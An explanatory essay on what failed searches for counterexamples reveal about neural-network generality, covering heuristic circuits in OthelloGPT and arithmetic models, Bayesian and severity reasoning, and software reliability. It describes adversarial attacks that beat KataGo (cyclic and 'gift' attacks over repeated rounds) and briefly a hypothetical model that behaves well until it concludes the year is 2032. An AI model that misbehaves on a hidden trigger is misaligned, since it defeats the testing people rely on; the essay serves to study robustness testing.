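# What a failed search for counterexamples shows about whether a neural network is general

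## What is claimed when a network is called general?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A training procedure sets these numbers automatically, starting from random values and changing them a little at a time, example after example, until the network's outputs are close enough to the right ones. The trained network may do its task very well, but whatever method it uses is somewhere in the parameters, and nobody can read it there as one reads a programmer's source code.

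To find out whether a network has learned a task in general, and not just the examples in its training data, we have to test it. One demanding test is to search for an input it gets wrong, using all the ingenuity and computing power available. Some of these searches succeed, even against Go programs stronger than any human player. When a search finds nothing, what we can conclude depends on what "general" means, and people use the word for at least three different claims.

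The domain is the stated set of inputs that a claim about a network covers. For a network that adds two whole numbers, let the domain be all pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, which makes one million inputs. The specification is the rule that gives the right output for each input in the domain, here the sum. A counterexample is an input in the domain for which the network's output breaks the specification. If the network outputs 005 instead of 1,005 for 457 + 548, that pair is a counterexample. A wrong answer to 12,000 + 7 is not a counterexample, because 12,000 is outside the domain. Survival means that a search for counterexamples has ended without finding one.

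Counterexamples often belong to a gap, which is a class of related inputs that the network gets wrong because it lacks the rule they need. In 457 + 548, the units digits sum to 15 and carry a 1. This raises the tens from 9 to 10, and the carry from the tens raises the hundreds from 9 to 10, which produces the leading 1. Suppose the network handles every other kind of carry and lacks only a rule for this chain. It then fails whenever the units digits sum to 10 or more and the tens digits and hundreds digits each sum to exactly 9. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits in each column, 45 sum to 10 or more and 10 sum to exactly 9, so the gap contains 45 × 10 × 10 = 4,500 of the million inputs.

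### Three claims

- Claim A: the network has a low error rate on a stated distribution, that is, given how often each input turns up.
- Claim B: the network gives the correct output for every input in the domain.
- Claim C: a general algorithm produces the answers, meaning one procedure that gives the right answer across the whole domain for the same reason each time.

The network with the ripple gap satisfies claim A by most people's standards. If every pair is equally likely, it errs 0.45% of the time. For a shop whose prices are all below 100, it never errs, because the hundreds digits never sum to 9. Claim B is false in both settings.

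Something similar happened with BERT, an early language model that scored highly on standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Harding and Sharadin (2024) retell the case in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Three crude rules explained most of BERT's success. One was to accept any conclusion that shares enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote examples where those rules give the wrong answer, BERT's scores fell.

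Claim B entails claim A for any distribution over the domain, but it does not entail claim C. The standard illustration comes from the philosophy of mind. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) asked whether the capacity to give sensible replies is enough for intelligence. He observed that two people can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, so a very large team could in principle list every one in which the second party's contributions make sense. A simple machine then stores the list. Each time the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the conversation so far, picks one at random and types its next line. Its replies are always sensible, but Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He answered the objection that the method depends on the one-hour limit by saying that programmers could in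 principle do the same for a test of any fixed length.

Philosophers still dispute what the machine proves about intelligence. Hanoch Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour is enough to show that it lacks intelligence, without examining its inner workings. That reply doesn't work for arithmetic, because a table with a million rows, one for each pair of numbers, produces exactly the same outputs as a perfect adder. The rows are independent, so someone could corrupt the row for 457 + 548 without affecting the row for 457 + 549. Claim B is true of the table and claim C is false, but no search over the table's outputs could reveal that claim C is false.

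The opposite combination, in which claim C holds and claim B fails, is more familiar. A person who has mastered long multiplication always uses a procedure that is right for every pair of whole numbers. When tired, the same person may forget to add a carried 3 while multiplying 4,738 by 659 and get the wrong answer. The mistake is in carrying out the algorithm, which itself has no counterexamples.

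### Bags of heuristics in real networks

Real networks are rarely plain tables, so a more serious alternative to claim C is that the network is a bag of heuristics, meaning many local rules that are each right for some inputs and together produce its answers. The main test cases have been two networks, one for a board game and one for arithmetic.

In Othello, a player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li and colleagues built OthelloGPT, which has eight layers and about 25 million parameters, to study what such a network represents internally. Its training data consisted of 20 million games of random legal moves, according to *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026). Its input is only the list of moves so far, and it never receives the board or the rules. Yet *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh,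 Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a linear classifier can recover the contents of the squares from the network's internal activity with better than 99% accuracy.

That looks like the first half of a general algorithm that works out the board and then checks which moves are legal. In 2024 a group that included two of Singh's co-authors examined both halves and found something more piecemeal. One neuron, for example, implements the rule that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 already hold discs, then B4, C4 and D4 count as the opponent's. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then have to correct the mistake. Other neurons respond to patterns of discs that make one particular square legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and in three of the layers, neurons each dedicated to a single square detected 75% of them almost perfectly. The group's best guess was that the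 network used a bag of independent heuristics, but they could not rule out that it had also learned a single succinct algorithm.

Singh and colleagues then automated the search. They fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activity from the state of the board, and the trees fit well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. Next they switched off the neurons tied to a given pattern. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the move that the pattern makes legal fell below 1% of its former value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern made the move legal. The rules therefore affect the network's move probabilities, but in most cases something else kept the probability above that threshold, and Singh and colleagues concluded that they were missing other mechanisms.

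OthelloGPT does not satisfy claim B either. Li and colleagues reported that its top-ranked move is illegal about once in 10,000 positions. Cao and colleagues applied a stricter standard, the total probability the network gives to illegal moves, and found that it rises as the game goes on, to 7.1% at move 58. They also describe Vafa and colleagues' tests of a version trained on real championship games. Its moves are almost always legal in ordinary play. Yet it predicts a move after one opening and rejects it after another that leads to the same board, whereas a network with one procedure for legality would treat the move the same way in both cases. When experimenters replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid.

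In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave four language models prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find which parts of each model affect the answer, they copied internal activity from one prompt into the processing of another and observed how the answer changed. About 1.5% of the neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to produce correct answers, and they could classify 91% of those neurons as implementing simple heuristics. For example, one neuron fires on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and another fires when a number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Each neuron adds a little to the scores of particular answers, and the model gives the answer with the highest total.

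With this method, Llama 3 8B, one of the four models, got 97% of additions right with numbers from 0 to 300. There are 90,601 such pairs, so it failed on roughly 2,700. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 additions it got right with 50 it got wrong. On average, more heuristics applied to the ones it got wrong, but their combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker. The errors therefore don't seem to come from having too few heuristics.

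They acknowledge as limits that they defined the types of heuristic by eye and that their models read a number like 226 as a single unit, which leaves little room for the digit-by-digit method taught at school. Later work has not settled the matter. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for separate digit positions across a wide range of models, and presents them as evidence of a structured process that goes beyond heuristics. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes a field divided into two camps. As evidence for the heuristic side, it cites models that add well in ordinary notation but do badly with unfamiliar symbols, or that treat A + B differently from B + A. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) adds that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model. In small networks trained only on modular addition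 (the arithmetic of clock faces), several groups have found recognisable mathematical algorithms, so claim C is at least sometimes true.

Part of the disagreement is over what would count as one algorithm. Let u, t and h stand for the digit sums of the units, tens and hundreds columns. An adder can then work out all its carries at once, without going column by column:

- into the tens: u ≥ 10
- into the hundreds: t ≥ 10, or (t ≥ 9 and u ≥ 10)
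- into the thousands: h ≥ 10, or (h ≥ 9 and t ≥ 10), or (h ≥ 9 and t ≥ 9 and u ≥ 10)

One sentence generates all six conditions, and the matching list for numbers of any length: a column receives a carry if some column to its right sums to at least 10 and every column in between sums to at least 9. An investigator who found six neurons, one for each condition, might well still report six local heuristics. Deleting the last of the six conditions produces the entire ripple gap of 4,500 pairs.

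Finding local rules in a network is therefore weak evidence against claim C. It matters more whether a short description generates all the rules, without omissions or exceptions. Proofs about mechanisms make use of the same shortness. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, an essay in favour of the heuristic view, concedes that almost anything decomposes into heuristics if their number is unlimited. It also warns that researchers find simple rules more easily than complicated structures, which biases the evidence toward the heuristic view. The 1,036 Othello patterns all follow from one short rule of the game. The evidence against claim C in OthelloGPT is the patterns for which nobody found a clean detector, together with the rules that misfire.

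### Does one counterexample refute claim C?

One counterexample refutes claim B but hardly affects claim A. Its bearing on claim C depends on why the error happened. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the internal rules and states behind a capacity, from performance, the behaviour that results when someone uses that capacity. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) brought this distinction to machine learning. A native English speaker who says "swimmed" knows the right form, but something interfered with using it. If the same speaker can't follow a sentence in Mandarin, it is because they don't know the language.

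Harding and Sharadin build the distinction into their account of what it means for a model to have a capability. Roughly, a model can add if, under some background conditions, such as a way of wording the question, it reliably gets the sum right whenever the best explanation of its output is that it was adding. The last clause excludes answers that are right by accident. For example, if someone tells a language model to answer 57 to whatever comes next and then asks for 23 + 34, the correct answer is no evidence that the model was adding. They propose testing for two things: the output should change when the numbers change, and it should stay the same when only the wording does.

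This is easier to satisfy than claim C. In a footnote, Harding and Sharadin allow that a man whose rule of thumb gave the right verdict on every vase could fairly count as able to detect forgeries, and by that reasoning Block's table can add.

One reason to read a network's error as a slip is that its output depends heavily on things that have nothing to do with the task. Changing the prompt, how the software picks each next word, or how it splits text into units can improve a model's score without changing its parameters. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites Hu and Frank for the same point, that incidental demands of a task can mask what a model is capable of. So if the adding network fails on 457 + 548 but succeeds when the same question is asked in words, it seems to have a rule that covers the case.

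The heuristic camp, however, cites very similar observations. A network whose answer changes with the notation or the order of the numbers may have a general procedure that something disrupts, or it may have separate rules for separate formats. People slip because they tire or lose track, but a network with frozen parameters and no randomness in its output always gives the same answer to the same input. Its slips must therefore have a persistent cause, such as limited numerical precision or interference between parts that serve different tasks.

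Psychologists deal with the ambiguity by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Firestone gives two examples. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they have poor control of their hands. When experimenters showed them objects resting on a surface or floating unsupported, they stared longer at the floating ones, which showed that they did know about gravity. Chimpanzees do not talk, but they may have the wrong vocal tract for it. When researchers taught one of them sign language, he learned some words but never acquired the grammar, so he seems to have lacked the competence for language.

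Firestone's own example of a missing competence in machines has the same form. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks on abstract puzzles. The networks learned to judge whether two shapes touch, or whether one encloses the other, but all nine stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes are the same or different. Poor image quality did not explain the failure, and the choice of answers was as simple for the networks as it is for people. Because these explanations were ruled out, Firestone accepts the failure as a deep one. If a failure could still be called a "slip" after such explanations were ruled out, no evidence could count against claim C.

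To test the adding network, we can vary the presentation of 457 + 548, then try other sums with the same long ripple, such as 126 + 874 and 308 + 697. If they all fail under every presentation, the network lacks the rule and claim C is false for this domain, although the network may still use a general algorithm on the smaller domain that excludes such sums. If the error disappears or remains isolated, a slip becomes more plausible. But a bag of heuristics can produce isolated errors too, since the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied got some sums wrong even though many heuristics applied to them.

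## How much should a failed search change one's belief?

If a search for a gap in the adding network finds no counterexample, how much we learn depends on two probabilities. The prior, p, is the probability of a gap before the search, and it has to come from other evidence, such as whether similar networks had gaps. The power, d, is the probability that the search finds a counterexample if the gap exists. Researchers can estimate d by planting gaps and counting how many the search finds.

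Imagine 1,000 networks, half of them with a gap, and a search with a power of 0.9. The 500 networks without a gap all survive. Of the 500 with a gap, the search exposes 450 and misses 50. That leaves 550 survivors, and 50 of them, or 9%, have a gap. In general, a fraction p(1 − d) of all networks have a gap and survive, and a fraction 1 − p have no gap and survive, so:

P(gap | survival) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

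| Prior p | Power d | Probability of a gap after survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 44% |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 66% |

The weak search barely lowers the probability of a gap, while the strong search lowers it a lot in both cases. Even after the strong search, though, a gap is still more likely than not if the prior was 0.95. A failed search multiplies the odds of a gap by 1 − d, where d is the search's power. A prior of 0.95 is odds of 19 to 1, which a search with power 0.9 cuts to 1.9 to 1. To lower that prior to the 9% in the top row, a search would need a power of about 0.995.

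The power d describes the whole procedure, including the program that checks the answers. If the search reaches a counterexample but the checker wrongly approves the network's output, the procedure misses it. Each value of d also applies only to a stated kind of gap. A search that nearly always finds a missing carry rule may have almost no chance of finding one corrupted row in a table.

The probability that a program has no faults after passing its tests depends on how likely it was to be fault-free beforehand, as well as on the power of the tests. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, give an example with 10,000 computer programs, in which any faulty program has a 5% chance of passing a series of tests. Other researchers had proposed reporting this as "95% confidence" that a program that passes has no faults. But if only 200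 of the programs are fault-free, all 200 pass along with about 490 of the 9,800 faulty ones, so a program that passes has a 200/690, or 29%, chance of being fault-free. Bertolino and Strigini add that if a notoriously incompetent team wrote one program and the best company in the field wrote another, passing the same few tests would give both the same confidence level, even though anyone would trust the company's program more.

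### Random tests

The simplest search draws inputs at random. If the network has an error rate of e, it passes one test with probability 1 − e and n independent tests with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/e, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a network passes all n tests, we can put a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on its error rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 passes, for example, the bound is 0.1%. The ripple gap affects 0.45% of all pairs, so about 665 random pairs are enough to find it 95% of the time.

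The rule supports only claim A, because its bound stays above zero however large n is. If the network gets one of its million pairs wrong, a million random draws will miss that pair 37% of the time, since some pairs come up repeatedly and others never do. Reaching a power of 95% takes three million draws, three times as many runs as testing every pair once.

The bound also holds only for the distribution that the tests came from, so a bound from tests on the shop's prices, which are all below 100, does not hold for the full domain. The rule does not apply to an adaptive search, meaning one trained or tuned against the network under test. Such a search chooses its inputs based on earlier results, so a million failed attempts are not a million independent draws. It may be far more or far less likely than random testing to find a counterexample if one exists.

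A tiny error rate can matter a great deal if the inputs later change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. A billion tests on today's documents could find no failures. Hilton's group at the Alignment Research Center tried to estimate probabilities too small for random tests to detect. They used small language models with one to four layers, and their stand-in for a catastrophe was a rare output in which the model ranked an arbitrary word, such as "tree", first. The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method was limited to roughly 100,000 runs.

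The best methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare event more common, then reweights the results to correct for the change. They beat a method that used the model's internal activity, which beat plain sampling. So it is possible to do better than the rule of three, at least when the inputs are as simple as these, with each word fragment drawn independently of the others.

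### An error rate of exactly zero

Claim B requires an error rate of exactly zero. If we spread our prior evenly over all error rates from 0 to 1, zero itself gets no probability, and no number of successful tests can change that. To learn anything about claim B, we have to give zero some prior probability.

Suppose we assign half of our prior probability to an error rate of exactly zero and spread the other half evenly over error rates from 0 to 1. A network with no errors is certain to pass all n tests. A network with error rate e passes n independent tests with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which averages 1/(n + 1) over all values of e. If a network passes all n tests, the probability that its error rate is zero is therefore 1 / (1 + 1/(n + 1)) = (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is 92% after ten tests and 99.9% after 1,000.

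Littlewood and Strigini (1993) derive the same fraction, with a different meaning, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They consider how far to trust a method of developing software that has succeeded in all n of its past projects. Starting from a prior that represents ignorance, they find that the expected chance of success on the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Under the same prior, the probability that the method never fails remains zero.

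Ten tests seem to raise the probability that a network is perfect so much because an even spread of error rates is a strange assumption. It puts half of the imperfect networks at error rates above 50%, and a few tests are enough to rule those out. If an imperfect network instead errs once in a trillion inputs, it passes a million tests with a probability of 0.999999, and passing them raises the probability that the network is perfect from 50% to only 50.000025%.

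Very rare errors do occur in ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. The adding network is an easier case because, if every pair is equally likely and the network always gives the same answer to the same pair, its error rate is either zero or at least one in a million. The three million random draws are therefore strong evidence for claim B. A language model that accepts long passages of text has so many possible inputs that its smallest possible nonzero error rate is too low to be of practical help.

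### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem long before neural networks became common. Rules for civil aircraft require that some systems fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how much testing a similar requirement would take. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about ten billion hours. Testing until the first failure would take, on average, more than a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

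Fixing faults as they turn up does not solve this problem. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate per input fell from 0.98 after one bug was removed to 0.00077 after six. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and estimated that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program met an aircraft standard. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years, because each successive bug tends to be rarer.

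Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. If an observer starts from a particular kind of ignorance about the failure rate, then after t hours without a failure, the odds are even that the system will run for another t hours without one. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds that the system will run for a million hours without failing must, in effect, already believe before testing that it is that reliable.

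These results concern systems that process inputs in real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, the testing would take 16 days. Neural networks can often run through test inputs much faster than real use would supply them. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after 20 years and agreed that cheaper computing had moved the limits, but denied having set a fixed numerical limit. They wrote that other doubts become more important with very long tests, such as whether the test equipment and the program that judges the outputs are trustworthy.

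They also argued that good engineering practice is stronger evidence that a program has no faults at all than that it has any particular low failure rate. Conservative Bayesian methods build on this idea. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) ask an expert only for the prior probability that the program is free of faults, and assume the worst about everything else.

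Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the most pessimistic prediction comes from putting all the remaining probability on a single failure rate between the extremes. A program that fails often would already have failed in testing, and one with a failure rate close to zero would do little harm in future use. Suppose the expert gives a probability of one half that the program never fails, and the program has passed n tests. The worst failure rate is then about 0.88/n, and the program still has an 83% chance of getting through the next n uses. Spreading the remaining probability evenly over all failure rates would have given 99.95% for n = 1,000. Strigini and Povyakalo call the apparent caution of the even spread deceptive. It is very pessimistic before testing, which is why confidence then rises so quickly.

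This works well for predicting how the program will perform over a limited period under the same conditions, but it does much less to support claim B. To get the most pessimistic value for the probability of perfection, we should put the alternatives just above zero, and then the tests don't change the expert's number. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against using their worst case for this purpose. Their predictions also fall back toward the expert's number as the period gets longer, and a single failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero. Related work by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) concerns systems simple enough to be "possibly perfect", which describes a short control program better than a language model with billions of parameters.

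### Ten searches with the same blind spot

One remedy for a weak search is to run more searches. Ten independent searches, each with a power of 0.2, have a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, of all missing a gap that exists. If the prior probability of a gap is 0.5 and all ten searches fail, the probability falls to about 10%, almost as much as it would after one failed search with a power of 0.9.

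But suppose the ten searches share a blind spot, so that if a gap exists, there is a 20% chance that all of them find it and an 80% chance that none does. Each search still has a power of 0.2, but the probability that all ten miss the gap is now 0.8. If they all fail, the probability of a gap is 44%, the same as after one failed search.

This can happen even if the searches do not copy each other. Suppose half of all gaps are easy, and each search finds an easy gap with probability 0.4, while the other half are beyond all the searches. The average power is again 0.2. The searches succeed or fail independently on any particular gap, yet all ten miss about half the time, because early failures are a sign that the gap is hard. After ten failed searches, the probability of a gap is 33%.

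Software engineers learned this from experiments on a different kind of redundancy. To guard against bugs, a critical system can run several programs written by separate teams and take a majority vote. Its reliability is easy to calculate if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the teams have no contact, because some inputs are harder than others. An input that makes one program fail is therefore more likely to make another fail too.

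We also can't assume that failures are independent just because no joint failures have turned up. Butler and Finelli describe three programs that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. The true rate of joint failures could be hundreds of times higher, say once in ten million hours, and a century of testing would probably still show none. So if ten teams have searched a network and found nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on whether their methods differ in which gaps they can find. Ten runs of the same method with different random starting points may provide little more evidence than one run.

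### Absence of evidence and severe tests

A failed search is evidence against a gap if the search had some power to find one. In 2009 the philosopher Elliott Sober examined the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" by asking how probable an observation is under each of two hypotheses. Here, a network survives the search with probability 1 if it has no gap and 1 − d if it has one, where d is the search's power. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of these probabilities, 1/(1 − d), which is 10 for a power of 0.9 and 1.25 for a power of 0.2. For a million random tests against an error rate of one in a trillion, it is 1.000001.

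Sober's main example was fossils. Failing to find a fossil intermediate between two species counts against common ancestry, but only slightly, because so few organisms leave fossils that anyone finds. Taken literally, the slogan is wrong about both fossils and networks, though it is nearly right for a weak search. Because the ratio does not include a prior, it does not give the probability of a gap.

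Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, also does without a prior and evaluates the test instead. In *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence*, Mayo (2004) holds that a test indicates the absence of an error if it would very probably have detected the error and did not. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) calls this probability the severity with which a claim has passed. If a search with a power of 0.9 finds nothing, the claim that there is no gap of the stated kind has passed with a severity of 0.9.

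One result can support different claims to very different degrees. If the adding network passes 1,000 random tests, the severities are as follows:

| Claim about the network | Severity |
|---|---|
| Its error rate is below 1% | 0.99996 |
| Its error rate is below 0.3% | 0.95 |
| Its error rate is below 0.1% | 0.63 |
| Its error rate is below 0.01% | 0.10 |
| It makes no errors on the million pairs | 0.001 |

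The row for 0.3% is the rule of three. The severity in the bottom row is so low because a network with one wrong pair would pass the 1,000 tests 99.9% of the time. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* objects that severity does not converge as data accumulate unless the threshold for accepting a claim depends on the sample size. This matters less here because, if a network really makes no errors, the severity of each claim in the table rises steadily toward 1 as the tests continue.

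If a network has a prior probability of 0.95 of having a gap, and a search with a power of 0.9 finds none, a Bayesian concludes that the probability of a gap is still 0.66. For a severity theorist, the claim that the network has no gap has passed with a severity of 0.9, as it would have if the prior were 0.5. Mayo does not regard this as a defect, since severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is.

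In the batch of 10,000 programs, each program that passes does so with a severity of 0.95, yet 71% of those that pass are faulty. However, Mayo makes an exception for cases in which the unknown quantity is the outcome of a random process with known frequencies, and a program drawn from that batch seems to be one. The dispute is over a single new network, for which nobody knows the frequencies. The Bayesian is right that anyone who has to decide whether to rely on that network needs some view of how likely a gap was before the search. But two people may disagree about the prior and still agree about the power, so a report of the search should give the power separately.

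They also disagree about the claim of zero errors. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who defend a Bayesian approach, object that severity cannot strongly support an exact universal claim, while a Bayesian can support one by giving it some prior probability. Mayo replies that tests should establish limited claims one at a time, and that comparing a claim with a poor rival makes support too easy to get. A single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, but it is hardly evidence that 90% of swans are white. Similarly, 1,000 correct sums overwhelmingly favour a network that never errs over one that errs half the time, but are almost no evidence against one that errs once in a million. A careful Bayesian accepts this too, as the calculation with one error in a trillion shows.

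People also disagree about claims chosen after seeing the results. Suppose investigators find the ripple gap, redraw the domain to exclude such sums, and announce that the same search found no counterexample in the new domain. If they would have excluded any failure they found, they were certain to reach this result, so its severity is zero. Mayo objects that standard Bayesian tests compare only how probable the data are under each hypothesis, so a claim made to fit the data can do as well as one stated in advance. A Bayesian can answer that the network still got the tested sums outside the gap right, and that the search might well have exposed other gaps if there had been any. The investigators can satisfy both sides by settling on the new domain first and then running a fresh search on it.

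## How strong was the search?

Nobody knows the power of a real search in advance, so the searchers have to estimate it, which is difficult. For example, some searches for weaknesses in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, missed a weakness that later searches found.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo uses a network that takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move, along with an estimate of who will win. The network learned through self-play, from games the program played against itself. Before each move, KataGo looks ahead with a tree search. It follows a promising line of moves to a new position, evaluates that position with the network, and uses the result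 to decide which line to follow next. Each of these passes is called a visit. More visits make the program stronger, and about 64 per move are enough for superhuman play.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim. The adversary started with random parameters and learned only from its own moves in games against the victim. When it looked ahead, it used the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. Its first opponents were early versions of KataGo that did little or no search, and it moved on to a stronger opponent whenever it won often enough.

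The first weakness took only 20 GPU-days to find (a GPU-day is one day of computing on a V100, a chip then common in data centres). The adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule and ran the attack again. The new adversary let KataGo build a ring of connected stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured all of it. This "cyclic attack" won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million. Training the adversary took about a tenth of the compute used to train KataGo.

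The adversary loses to amateurs, so it beats KataGo only because KataGo blunders. Nobody can list the best move in every Go position, but *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) uses a specification that is easier to check: the program should not make game-losing blunders that a competent human would avoid. Amateurs stop the cyclic attack almost every time by capturing the small group inside the ring before they lose the ring. Each position in which KataGo fails to do this is a counterexample, and together these positions form a gap.

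### A new attack for every defence

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began training it against the cyclic attack in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of self-play games started from hand-written positions with a ring already on the board, later rising to a few tenths of a percent. The defended network never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then resumed training the adversary against the defended network. Using 8% as much compute as the defence, the adversary went from winning no games to winning 92%. They don't report the number of visits for that figure, but at 4,096 visits one of their cyclic adversaries won 65% of its games against the network from December 2023.

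They also trained an adversary that did not use rings. It led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and the rule against repeating an earlier board then stopped KataGo from capturing back. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary won none of 200 games, and the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. By the rule of three, 200 games without a KataGo loss put a 95% upper confidence bound of 1.5% on the gift adversary's win rate. The bound applies only to that adversary. A new adversary, fine-tuned for 293 GPU-days, won 75% of games against the May network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

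Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, they first trained the victim until it stopped improving against the latest adversary. The victim played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of that adversary and the rest against itself. They then trained the adversary against the improved victim. After the ninth round, the adversary, trained with 26% as much compute as the victim, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

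| Defended network | Win rate of an adversary it had trained against | Win rate of a newer adversary at 4,096 visits | Fine-tuning of the newer adversary (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 1,098 |
| May 2024 | 3% | 75% | 293 |
| After nine rounds | about 3% | 59% | 1,005 |

A search that developers have already used in training is a weak test afterwards, because the training removed the errors that the search finds. Testing the network against the same adversary again mostly shows that the training worked. To find out whether the gap has closed, researchers need an adaptive search that starts after the defence is finished.

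The nine rounds are also evidence about claim C, that a general algorithm produces the answers. All nine adversaries used rings, but the details differed. For example, the second put a very large group inside the ring, while the ninth put a small diamond there. Human players see these as the same attack and find every version equally easy to stop. A network with a general rule for when a ring is in danger would not need separate training on each variant, but the victims learned to beat each one and then lost to the next.

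More look-ahead can partly hide a weakness in the network. Tseng and colleagues trained a fresh adversary against the final victim, starting from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet discovered rings. It still learned a cyclic attack, using less than 5% of the victim's compute, and won 81% of games when the victim had 512 visits. When the victim had 4,096 visits, it won only 4%. The victim's network was the same in both cases, so the extra look-ahead prevented most of the blunders. Anyone relying on KataGo as a player should test it with as much search as it will have in use. Results with little search are more informative about what the network itself has learned, and with a single visit every defended victim remained vulnerable.

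### The rounds in which the adversary failed

In rounds five, six and eight, the adversary did badly against any victim that used 16 visits or more. If Tseng and colleagues had run out of money after round five, their search would have ended with one of these failures, after four rounds that had each produced a working attack. The fifth adversary started from the fourth and trained for 862 GPU-days, about 70 times the compute the victim had needed for its latest defence. Its progress was so slow that they stopped the run while its opponent was still using only 32 visits.

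Someone who stopped there would probably have concluded that four rounds of attack had found every variant and that the network had learned to protect its rings. They could have truthfully reported that the search was adaptive and used more resources than three of the four successful searches.

The ninth adversary beat all nine victims at 4,096 visits, including the three that had seemed robust. Tseng and colleagues guess that the weak adversaries got stuck refining the first attack that worked a little, and that their victims were no more robust than the final victim. They allow that an attack on those victims may have taken longer to find, since the ninth adversary improved faster than the stuck ones had. They think it equally plausible that the result of training depends heavily on where it starts and what it happens to find first. The failures in rounds six and eight are less surprising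 than the one in round five, because those two runs each stopped after about 300 GPU-days.

In hindsight, all nine victims had a gap and six of the nine searches found a good attack, so we can roughly estimate this search's power at two-thirds. The 95% interval runs from 30% to 93%, and even that assumes the rounds were independent, although each adversary continued from the last. Someone who had just watched four attacks succeed might have given the fifth victim a 90% chance of having a gap, or odds of 9 to 1. A failed search with a power of two-thirds would cut those odds to 3 to 1, so a gap would still have been 75% likely.

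Nobody could have known the search's power in round five. By then it had succeeded four times and failed once, and the failure could have meant either that the search had missed a gap or that there was none. Anyone who judged the search by its four successes would have put its power near 100% and trusted the network.

### What compute and restarts can tell us

Researchers usually measure a search's strength by the compute spent on it. This measure is more useful if they also report the success rate at several levels of compute, because a rate that is still rising when the search ends suggests that more compute would find more counterexamples. But the rate can also rise suddenly. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found the strategy that works against KataGo at high visits. A team that stopped before then would have reported that the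 search had failed.

Tseng and colleagues saw the opposite pattern with the fresh adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits. It improved steadily, then stalled at about 1,400 GPU-days with no wins at 8,192 visits. They could not tell whether it would stay stalled or suddenly improve as the original adversary had. The final victim was beatable at 8,192 visits, since the ninth adversary was beating it at 65,536.

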